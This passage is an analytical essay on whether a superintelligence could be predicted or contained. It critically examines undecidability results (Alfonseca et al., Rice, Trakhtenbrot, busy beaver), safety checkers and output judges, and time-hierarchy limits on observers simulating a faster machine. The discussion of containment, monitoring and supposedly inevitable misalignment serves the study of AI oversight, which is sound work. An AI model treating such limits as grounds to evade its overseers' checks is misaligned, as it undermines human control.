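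Rummens and Cuypers make a better objection to Scriven's conclusion. They distinguish an embedded predictor, whose prediction is a physical event in the universe it describes, from an imaginary external observer, whose prediction has no effect on anything. The external observer has enough information to deduce correctly both what the embedded predictor will print and that the agent will do the opposite. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, similarly denies that the paradox shows that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable.

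### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) generalized the paradox into theorems about anything that predicts, observes or remembers. He began with the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

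A device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every history with that setup, its answer Y is +1 exactly when Γ = γ. The definition does not restrict how the device works, so the theorems would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem.

Wolpert proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer. One is −Y, the opposite of the device's own answer Y. If the device is asked "is your answer no?", it is wrong whichever answer it gives. Wolpert concluded that, in a limited sense, the French mathematician Laplace was wrong to claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. The sense is very limited, because Wolpert also proved that for every quantity there is some device that infers it.

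His theorem about two devices requires them to be distinguishable, which means that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers. A grid, adapted from one of Wolpert's examples, makes the proof easy to see. Each cell records whether the two devices give the same answer under that pair of setups:

| | Second device, setup 1 | Second device, setup 2 |
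|---|---|---|
| First device, setup 1 | same | same |
| First device, setup 2 | different | different |

The first device needs two kinds of row to infer the second device's answer, and it has both. One is "same" throughout, for the question "is its answer yes?", and the other is "different" throughout, for "is its answer no?". The second device would need a column of each kind to infer the first's answer. But a column that is "different" throughout would cross the row that is "same" throughout, and the cell where they meet cannot be both. The same contradiction arises in a grid of any size.

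A related theorem is that no two devices can each force the other into any chosen setup while correctly inferring its answer, whether or not the devices are distinguishable. The theorem reappears in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

The theorem about two devices applies regardless of which is more capable, so it supports the strong claim less than it might seem to. It would prevent humans from inferring the conclusions of a superintelligence that could infer theirs, but it would also prevent a superintelligence from inferring the conclusions of any simple device that could infer its own. In the grid, the first device behaves like an inverter with a switch, repeating the second device's answer in one position and reversing it in the other.

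The theorem also only rules out guaranteed correctness. Wolpert gave a probabilistic version for two devices that each have two equally likely setups, with each device's setup independent of the other's. He measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss, and showed that the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.

In this case a sharper bound holds, and the two accuracies sum to at most 1. Let a and b be the average agreements in the top row of the grid, and c and d those in the bottom row, each from −1 (always different) to +1 (always the same). The accuracies are |a + b − c − d|/4 and |a + c − b − d|/4, and their sum equals the larger of |a − d|/2 and |b − c|/2, which is at most 1. Both devices can therefore have an accuracy of 1/2, which means being right 75% of the time, but if one is always right, the other does no better than a coin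 toss.

Because Wolpert's definitions do not depend on the order of events, his limits apply to memory as well as prediction. A device can fail to report a past event correctly even with the right answer stored in its program. The questions on which a device must fail involve its own answer, and another device could record the same event correctly, so this is not a general limit on understanding past events.

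### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Some agents defy predictions because they benefit from doing so. In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ, so a player will lose if the other can predict their move. If both know that a dollar is at stake, each should play heads with probability one half. Each can then predict the other's probabilities, but not which side the other will choose next.

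In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012), a manuscript of work first published in 2001, Foster and Young replaced the dollar with treats such as ice cream and coke. Neither player knows how much the other values the treats. They play every day, and each tries to learn from past moves how likely the other is to play heads next.

Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails every day, A wants their choices to match, B wants them to differ, and both think only about the current day. If A is certain to play heads and B predicts this, B will certainly play tails. But if A had predicted that, A would have played tails too. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising, and a strictly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to that player.

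Suppose B values winning with tails at 2, winning with heads at 1, and losing at −1. If A plays heads with probability q, B's expected value is 1 − 2q from heads and 3q − 1 from tails. These are equal only when q = 0.4. If she forecasts that q is 0.401, she plays tails for certain. Her forecast depends on the history of play, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, while her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that her forecast is exactly the one that makes her indifferent is therefore zero.

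Foster and Young extended this result, which builds on work by the economist James Jordan, to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Each player's payoffs also include small random changes that only that player sees. The players are perfectly rational and may use any rule to learn from the actions they observe. For almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

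Foster and Young wrote in the manuscript's abstract that someone predicts badly in "almost every time period", which is more than the theorem establishes. The abstract of the journal version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), has the more careful wording "a positive fraction of the time".

Both players here are perfectly rational, so there is no capability gap between them. An onlooker may also predict better than either of them. Under one simple learning rule, each player treats the other's past frequency of heads as a forecast and plays the best reply. In games like matching pennies, these frequencies then approach an equilibrium, so the onlooker could forecast roughly how often heads will come up over a long period.

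The theorem holds whatever the players believe at the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved, in a theorem Foster and Young cite, that rational players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. The two theorems are compatible, because Foster and Young's implies that the players in their games almost never meet this condition. The economist John Nachbar had already argued that the condition is very hard to meet in games of this kind.

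### A theorem against superhuman AI

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, used game theory to prove that four assumptions cannot all be true:

1. A superhuman AI exists. It outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.
2. The human has access to the AI's source code and so knows its strategy.
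3. The human is rational and plays the best reply to that strategy.
4. The human has "freedom of the mind", so the AI cannot copy her brain to predict her.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The total prize grows each turn, and the player who stops gets the larger share. On the last turn, a player earns more by stopping than by continuing. The other player expects this and so does better by stopping one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every turn back to the first. Players who reason this way stop immediately and split a very small prize. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue at first and earn more.

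In a long game, an AI that stopped on the first turn more than 75% of the time would do worse than an average person, so a superhuman AI must continue past the first turn at least 25% of the time. But the human has read the AI's code and can choose the most profitable moment to stop, while the AI cannot predict what the human will do. The human therefore earns more than the AI, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is superhuman.

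Ismail's theorem assumes, contrary to Vinge, that humans can predict a superhuman AI by reading its code. The result depends mostly on this access being one-sided. Ismail accepts that without freedom of the mind, the AI might predict the human and outperform her instead. His definition of "superhuman" is also very strict, since a machine that beat people at everything except long centipede games would not qualify.

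### Keeping the prediction from the agent

An agent cannot deliberately defy a prediction it has no way of knowing. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a world with deterministic, computable physics, where scientists want to predict what a cook called John will make for breakfast. The evening before, they scan his apartment and brain, then lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show him afterwards that it had predicted his omelette. Most ordinary predictions do not need to be hidden in this way. For example, Rummens and Cuypers note that an astronomer can ignore the effect of her calculations on Jupiter's orbit.

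A prediction would be harder to keep secret from a superintelligence, which might work out what people expect of it without being told. A capability gap could therefore matter here, although none of these theorems includes one. The superintelligence would also need a reason to defy the prediction. A chess engine that is told which move a spectator expects will normally still play the move it rates best. If that is the expected move, the engine could defy the prediction only by playing a worse one. Similarly, it could defy a prediction that it will win only by failing to win.

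In a conflict, an agent may have good reason to be unpredictable. A burglar choosing between two doors wants to avoid the one the guard expects, and he needs only a coin toss to make his choice unpredictable. The guard can toss a coin too. If the burglar can't see which door the guard picks, the guard will be at the right door half the time, however clever the burglar is.

Defiance also does not make an action hard to understand afterwards. Once the diner has ordered, her friend can explain her choice completely. She chose the ratatouille because he said she would have the pasta.

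## The theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a superintelligence will do harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm humans. The proof is a short argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program stops. A journal version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Yampolskiy's proof was about exact decisions, whereas this theorem is about an outcome that people care about a great deal. If it applied to superintelligence in particular, it would come much closer to Vinge's strong claim.

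### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world. Containing R means blocking it whenever it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise, so a controller that blocks everything does not count. The controller needs a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes, returning TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not.

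They do not define harm. They assume only that the machine's programming language has an instruction, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time. They then write a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I and does the following:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

Step 1 cannot hurt anyone, because T only reads and writes its own tape. The program reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I, and Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would return TRUE in exactly those cases. An algorithm that computed Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so no algorithm computes Harm.

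A proof of this kind is called a reduction, because it reduces a problem already known to be unsolvable to a new one. Suppose, for example, that T is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A correct answer from Harm about HaltHarm would then settle whether the theorem is true. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a forbidden safe if it ever finds an exception. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so anyone watching the program would see the safe stay closed for a very long time, whether or not the conjecture is true.

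The theorem rules out Harm regardless of how Harm works, so it doesn't depend on Alfonseca and colleagues' further claim that any solution to the harm problem would have to simulate R in isolation. That claim is false, since a checker that used Wiles's proof could clear the Fermat program without running any of it.

A checker can compute Harm correctly for every harmful program by running a simulated copy and returning TRUE if the copy reaches the harmful instruction. But if a harmless program runs forever, the checker never answers. Pérez-Acle proves that this asymmetry is unavoidable for prohibitions. Finite evidence can confirm every breach, but no method of checking finite evidence can confirm every case of compliance without also clearing some programs that break the rule. For a duty such as "eventually answer every request", finite evidence is not enough to confirm either a breach or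 compliance, because a breach is an endless wait and compliance involves infinitely many requests.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, not only harm, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A program's behaviour here means what output, if any, it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

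Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the standard proof. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.) Choose any program Q that has it. Given a Turing machine T and an input I, build a new program that responds to any input y as follows:

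1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Do whatever Q would do with y.

If T halts on I, the new program behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program outputs nothing and does not have the property. An algorithm that could detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

For example, suppose the property is answering "no" to every request, and Q is a program that prints "no" whatever anyone types. The new program first runs T on I and then prints "no". It refuses every request if T halts on I, and hangs otherwise.

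Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. It covers only non-trivial properties of what a machine does. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, some machines have at most 100 states and others have more, and anyone can check this by counting.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, since displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property. This does not follow, because people can recognise one superintelligence from its achievements without an algorithm that classifies every possible program, just as a chess spectator can tell that an engine is stronger than she is without a general test for strong chess programs.

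### From all programs to one superintelligence

The theorem covers the set of all programs, whereas the strong claim is about the superintelligences people might build. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with an assumption. They put no limit on the complexity of a superintelligence or of its world, and infer that R can do whatever a universal machine can do and that any input to such a machine may turn up in D. A superintelligence could then run any program on any input, so they conclude that containing it is impossible.

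Undecidability can apply to one given system, not only to infinite families of programs, because that system might face infinitely many situations D. Suppose R is an interpreter that runs whatever program it finds in D, including any harmful instructions. D could then contain HaltHarm together with any T and I, so no algorithm can decide, for every D, whether R will do harm.

But a system that can run any program need not run every program it is given. Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption with Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". A person can work through any program by hand but does not carry out every instruction she reads. Similarly, if an engineer removed HarmHumans() from the interpreter, the interpreter could still simulate every Turing machine, and the correct value of Harm would be FALSE for every D.

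The argument therefore requires, in addition to universality, a system whose decision to do harm can depend on the result of any computation. A superintelligence might have such a design, but the assumption about computing ability does not establish that it would.

An interpreter needs no intelligence to satisfy the argument. An old laptop running an ordinary programming language would be enough if it had unlimited memory and a connection to something dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. They reply that the same confidence may not be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about machines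 that learn. This may well be right, but it is an argument about learning, whereas the theorem also applies to phones.

A smarter predictor would not help either. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, even a superintelligence cannot compute Harm, or decide in general whether programs written by schoolchildren will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues present their result as a limit on using one AI to guarantee the safety of another, but it applies to every predictor, whether or not the system being predicted is more capable.

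The theorem also doesn't rule out understanding harm after it has happened. If HaltHarm hurts someone, the record of its run will show that it did so because T halted.

### Checkers that may answer "unsure"

Harm must return TRUE or FALSE for every input. Without that requirement, a useful checker is easy to write. For example, it could return "safe" if the program's code contains no harmful instruction and "unsure" otherwise. It would never label a harmful program "safe", though it would return "unsure" for many harmless ones.

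Pérez-Acle states this precisely. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of safe programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to let through. The gatekeeper must admit a set A that includes everything in O and nothing unsafe, so O ⊆ A ⊆ P. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some algorithm decides membership in such an A. If O includes every safe program, no such algorithm exists. If O contains only programs of a simple, recognisable form, the task may be trivial. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system is a working example. It examines small programs that users want to run inside the core of the system, admits the ones it can prove safe, and rejects the rest.

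For every checker that never wrongly certifies a program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. Because the checker never wrongly certifies a program, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program never does the forbidden thing. The program is not much longer than the checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was under 950 characters.

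This is a worst-case result. Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe, excluding the few he could not classify. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

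So most random programs that misbehave do so almost immediately. We shouldn't expect the same of programs that people write on purpose, since a calendar app, for example, may do nothing unusual until a particular date. But the experiment shows that very accurate prediction over a large population of programs is possible even when the problem is undecidable.

### The busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns Turing machines with n states, not counting the halt state, and two symbols, blank and non-blank. Each machine starts on a blank tape. A busy beaver is a machine that leaves the most non-blank symbols on the tape among those that eventually halt. No algorithm can decide, for machines of every size, whether a given machine is a busy beaver.

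When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had solved the problem only for machines with up to four states. The five-state champion, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 non-blank symbols. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it, and any of them might have eventually halted and beaten the record. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence for harm would be harder still, since these machines are far simpler than the AI programs people use every day.

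In July 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by proving that 47,176,870 steps is the maximum for any five-state machine that halts. The proof was verified in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. A five-state machine has ten rules, each with 24 possible forms, so there are 24¹⁰ such machines, or about 63 trillion. The proof had to cover only about 181 million of them, because the rest were equivalent to others or otherwise redundant.

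The method used a collection of checkers, each of which detected one pattern of endless behaviour and returned "unsure" for machines that did not fit it. The last few machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine one step at a time.

A modern computer can now decide whether any five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps, which takes about a second. If the machine has not halted by then, it never will. The general problem is still undecidable. For every n, there is a maximum number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting, and anyone who knew it could use the same test, but no algorithm can calculate that maximum for every n. Any fixed collection of checkers will therefore fail on some larger machine, and mathematicians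 will need a new idea to deal with it.

The five-state case also weakens the comparison with superintelligence. Those machines were tiny but hard to analyse, because they came from a list of every possible set of rules and nobody had designed them to be understood. A billion-line program can be easy to show harmless if none of its lines can do harm. So a superintelligence's size is not, by itself, a reason to think its behaviour would be harder to decide than a busy beaver's.

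### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for building only programs that stop, which would avoid the problem of programs that might run forever. They call an AI aligned if a judge function approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned in this sense, but designers can build an AI from components with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties.

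Their main example is a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then stops. If its input is always L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each of them and show every output to the judge. The question is then decidable, but the check is hardly practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

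A system's other non-trivial properties can be undecidable even when halting is decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues go on to say. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, does harm if T has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This program halts on every input. But it does harm on some input if and only if T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide, for every program of this form, whether it is harmless on all inputs. The neural network can be checked because its inputs are limited and it is guaranteed to stop.

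If a program is guaranteed to halt, anyone can find out what it will do on a particular input by running a copy. Melo and colleagues use this in a second proposal, in which the judge examines each output before the system releases it and replaces any it rejects with an approved default answer. Every released output then has the judge's approval, even if the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

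This design is mathematically sound, but if the output is a sequence of actions in the world, the judge has to determine whether those actions would hurt anyone, which was the original question. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and that a system can be misaligned even when its alignment is decidable.

They also explain that a language model is guaranteed to halt because it stops after a maximum number of words, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop. They suggest adding a step counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state.

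### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness does not remove the problem, citing a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, meaning finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as the people in a queue and who stands behind whom. A sentence of first-order logic describes a structure with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object". For any one finite structure, a computer can check whether such a sentence is true by going through its objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, provided the vocabulary includes at least one relation between pairs of objects.

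The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, write a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M as a grid of moments and tape cells. It states that:

1. The moments come in order, starting from a first one.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting position.
3. Each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules.
4. At some moment, M halts.

If M halts, its run is a finite structure in which φ is true. If M never halts, "not φ" is true in every finite structure. Suppose an algorithm could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures. You could then solve the halting problem by running M alongside that algorithm until either M halted or "not φ" appeared on the list.

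Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure. He argues that this is not enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because the guarantee would have to cover whatever finite configuration the AI turned into next. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but it is a weak reply to Melo and colleagues because it brings back the infinite family that the restriction to finite machines had removed. "All finite structures" includes structures larger than any computer that could ever exist. With a maximum size, only finitely many structures remain, and an exhaustive search can in principle settle the question for all of them.

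It also covers all sentences, whereas a designer may need to prove only one. Some sentences are easy to prove for every finite structure at once. For example, every finite queue with at least one person in it has a last person. Melo and colleagues proposed building particular machines with the proof included, rather than certifying every finite machine.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a separate theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on the rewriting rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

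A small example shows that this conclusion is too strong. In this example, a program is safe if it returns a number for every input, and the rewriting rule depends on the program's answer to input 0. If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all of the program's answers. If it is odd, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem because it turns some safe programs into unsafe ones and never turns a program that answers nothing into a safe one. A program that always answers 0 has successors that always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The successors never stop changing, but they are all safe because the answer to input 0 stays even. The rule's effect on this program is therefore predictable, even though no algorithm can predict its effect on every program.

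### Whether misalignment is inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) draw the boldest conclusion in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue from Gödel's and Turing's results that misalignment is inevitable in any AI general enough to be a universal computer, and that people should manage it by letting diverse AIs compete. The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable".

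Their argument from Gödel starts from the fact that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They say a general AI working within such a system will come across these statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results. Any system of constraints placed on the AI will be incomplete in the same way.

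Gödel's second theorem does limit what can be proved about the safety of a single, fixed program. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, and does harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but this cannot be proved from the axioms. Still, the program is as simple as the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and most mathematicians would confidently predict that it will never do any harm. To conclude that misalignment is inevitable, one would have to show that an AI's good behaviour must depend on statements that nobody can prove. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assert that a general AI will encounter such statements, but they do not show that anything harmful depends on them.

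Their argument from Turing is about whether an AI agent's outputs eventually become constant. For any Turing machine M and input x, they imagine an agent that simulates M on x. Its outputs become constant if M halts and keep changing if M does not. They correctly conclude that no algorithm can tell, for every such agent, whether its outputs become constant, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem.

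The paper then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", where LLM stands for large language model. That step fails because the reduction shows that no single method works for all agents, which doesn't imply that every agent is beyond analysis. For example, we can analyze an agent that always replies "hello", since it has already settled down.

Undecidability implies that misalignment is not inevitable. If every sufficiently general AI were misaligned, a program that always printed "misaligned" would correctly decide whether any given one was aligned. The question can be undecidable only if some of these systems are aligned and others are not. So if Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues could prove that alignment is undecidable for general AI, they would also prove that aligned general AI is possible.

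Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws a more careful conclusion from the same family of theorems. He grants that they are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. But he argues that the worst case is still the right standard for a general guarantee, which must hold in rare and difficult conditions as well as typical ones.

He is right about general guarantees, but a company that wants to know whether its own AI is safe in every situation the AI could face only needs a worst-case guarantee for that one system. The undecidability theorems rule out a method for certifying every possible program, which the company doesn't need. Whether the company can get its guarantee depends on how it built the AI, how many situations it has to consider and how much computing time it has.

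## Predictors with less computing time than the system they predict

The undecidability theorems allow a predictor unlimited time. Someone forecasting a superintelligence's next action has a deadline, and the superintelligence may do more computing before then than all the forecaster's machines could do in a year. Of the theorems that people apply to Vinge's claim, the time hierarchy theorem concerns such a gap in resources most directly. It proves that enough additional computing time makes some problems solvable that were not solvable within the original limit.

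### The diagonal argument with a clock

Complexity theorists measure a program's running time in steps, as a function of the length of its input, n bits. A program solves a problem in time n² if it takes at most a constant multiple of n² steps on every input of length n.

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in *On the computational complexity of algorithms*. Rao (2024) gives the modern version in *Lecture 5*. If r(n) log r(n) becomes negligible compared with t(n) as the input length n grows, then there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in time t(n) but no program solves in time r(n).

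The theorem applies only to time limits that a machine can compute within the limit itself, which include n², 2ⁿ and almost any other limit one would think of. It would be false without this condition, because Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that there are unusual limits at which even an enormous increase in time makes no new problem solvable.

Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, show the idea of the proof by comparing time n with time n^1.5. They describe a program D that takes the text of a program x, of length n, and does the following:

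1. Run x on its own text for at most n^1.4 steps.
2. If x has answered yes or no by then, give the opposite answer.
3. If x has not answered, answer "no".

D always finishes in time n^1.5. Suppose that some program M always gives the same answer as D but takes only time n. Simulating M slows it down by a factor of about log n, and n log n is smaller than n^1.4 when n is large. So if M's text is long enough, D finishes simulating M on that text and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the supposition. M's text can always be made long enough by adding redundant lines.

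This argument adds a clock to the proof that no algorithm can decide halting. The clock ensures that D always finishes, and it also creates a capability gap, since D can contradict M only because D has more time. A program with time n^1.5 could match all of D's answers, since D itself runs in that time.

The logarithm in the theorem comes from the extra time that simulation takes. Hartmanis and Stearns needed about T² steps to simulate T steps of any machine, and a year later Fred Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about T log T. Ignoring constant factors, if both machines run at a trillion steps a second, simulating one second of work would take about 32,000 years by the first method and 40 seconds by the second.

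### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applied the theorem to people, dogs and anything else that makes decisions. He wanted to explain why a choice feels open until we have made it, even if our brains are deterministic. He started from the halting problem, but in the proof of its undecidability a decider can think forever, so he added a deadline. A decider that has not said yes after T steps counts as having said no, just as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight.

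Lloyd numbers all the deciders and all the questions they might face. Let f(d, k) be 1 if decider d says yes to question k in time, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can compute f by running d with a stopwatch. Suppose that some method could always compute it within the time limit T. Lloyd then defines a new decider, g, that says the opposite of what decider k says to question k:

g(k) = 1 − f(k, k).

Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also meets the deadline and has a number on the list. On the question with that number, g's answer would have to equal 1 minus itself, which is impossible for both 0 and 1. Any general method for predicting what deciders do within time T must therefore sometimes take longer than T. Lloyd concluded that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

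He also makes a stronger claim, that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in, on average, at least as much computing effort as we do. The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that prediction sometimes takes that much effort. His lunches with his wife are a counterexample. For years they went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as she knew he would. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to methods that work for every decider and every question, and she had to predict only one decider facing one menu.

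### A predictor with slightly more time

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, found an obvious problem with the same argument. Even if Bob cannot predict himself, the theorem does not rule out Alice predicting him, and she needs only "a bit more" computing power than he has. Aaronson notes that a program taking n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

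That exponent is enough only for very large n. If simulation multiplies the number of steps by log(n²), then n^2.0001 steps are not enough until n has more than 55,000 digits. But the point holds at realistic sizes too, because the logarithm is small. For a trillion steps it is about 40, so an Alice who computes about 40 times as fast as Bob, with some allowance for constant factors, could finish simulating him before he decides. She would only have to keep the prediction from him until he decides.

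Aaronson therefore set aside computational obstacles to prediction and turned to physical ones, such as whether Alice could ever collect enough information about Bob's brain. This was reasonable for his purpose of asking whether humans are predictable in principle. In Vinge's case, however, Alice is human and Bob is a superintelligence with more computing power than she has. Aaronson's reply doesn't help her, and the theorem seems to apply.

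### One second of a machine a million times faster

Suppose a machine runs a million times as fast as its observers' fastest computer. The observers have a copy of its program, a record of its inputs and enough memory, and their computer needs one step to reproduce each of the machine's steps. Reproducing one second of the machine's activity then takes them a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

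| Time the machine runs | Time the observers need |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |

The observers keep falling further behind. After a year they will have reproduced about 32 seconds of the machine's run. If each of the machine's steps takes them ten steps to reproduce, every figure in the right-hand column is ten times as large.

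The observers can still work out what the machine does in any particular second, but this takes them 12 days, which is usually too late for a prediction. It can be soon enough if the machine acts slowly. For example, if the machine spends one second devising a plan that takes two months to carry out, and does not revise it, the observers will know the plan about seven weeks before it is completed. If they can pause the machine, they can also let it run for one second, wait for their simulation to catch up, and start it again. This would sacrifice most of the machine's speed but keep it as predictable as any other program.

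The table also assumes that the observers have to repeat every step. If the machine adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁵ one at a time, a person who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the answer sooner with a pencil. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems allow no such shortcut, so whether the theorem supports Vinge depends on which problems those are.

### Rare failures on artificial questions

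The theorem does not cover the example of a machine a million times faster, because a million is a constant and the definition of "time n²" ignores constants. An engineer can make a Turing machine do the same work in a millionth of the steps by giving it a larger alphabet, so that one cell holds what used to fill many. The theorem applies only if the ratio between the two machines' computing times keeps growing as the inputs get longer. Theorists have proved versions for models closer to ordinary computers in which some constant factor is enough, but these too are about solving a problem for inputs of every length.

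The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning that it applies to long enough inputs but not to any particular length. If simulating M takes 100 × n × log₂ n steps, D has enough time to finish only when n is above about 440 million bits, or 55 megabytes. The argument doesn't show that M makes a mistake on any shorter input.

Even among long inputs, the mistakes may be very rare. The proof guarantees that M is wrong about its own text when padded with redundant lines, and about programs that behave identically. If M's code is 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores whatever follows it, about one long input in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰¹) starts with that code. M could be right about nearly all the others.

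The question that M gets wrong is also an odd one, asked only to prove the theorem. D outputs the opposite of what a given program would output when run on its own text. People who wonder about a superintelligence want to know whether it will cure a disease or seize a power station. Some questions like these may be just as hard, but showing this would need a separate proof.

A program can store the answer to any fixed question. Either "print yes" or "print no" correctly predicts whether a given machine will seize a given power station, and both run instantly. A longer program can store a whole table. Chess players already use tables that give the result of every position with up to seven pieces, assuming perfect play. With such a table, someone using an old phone can predict how an endgame between two perfect players will finish. The theorem limits only how fast programs can run, regardless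 of how much work went into the table beforehand or whether anyone has grounds to believe the output.

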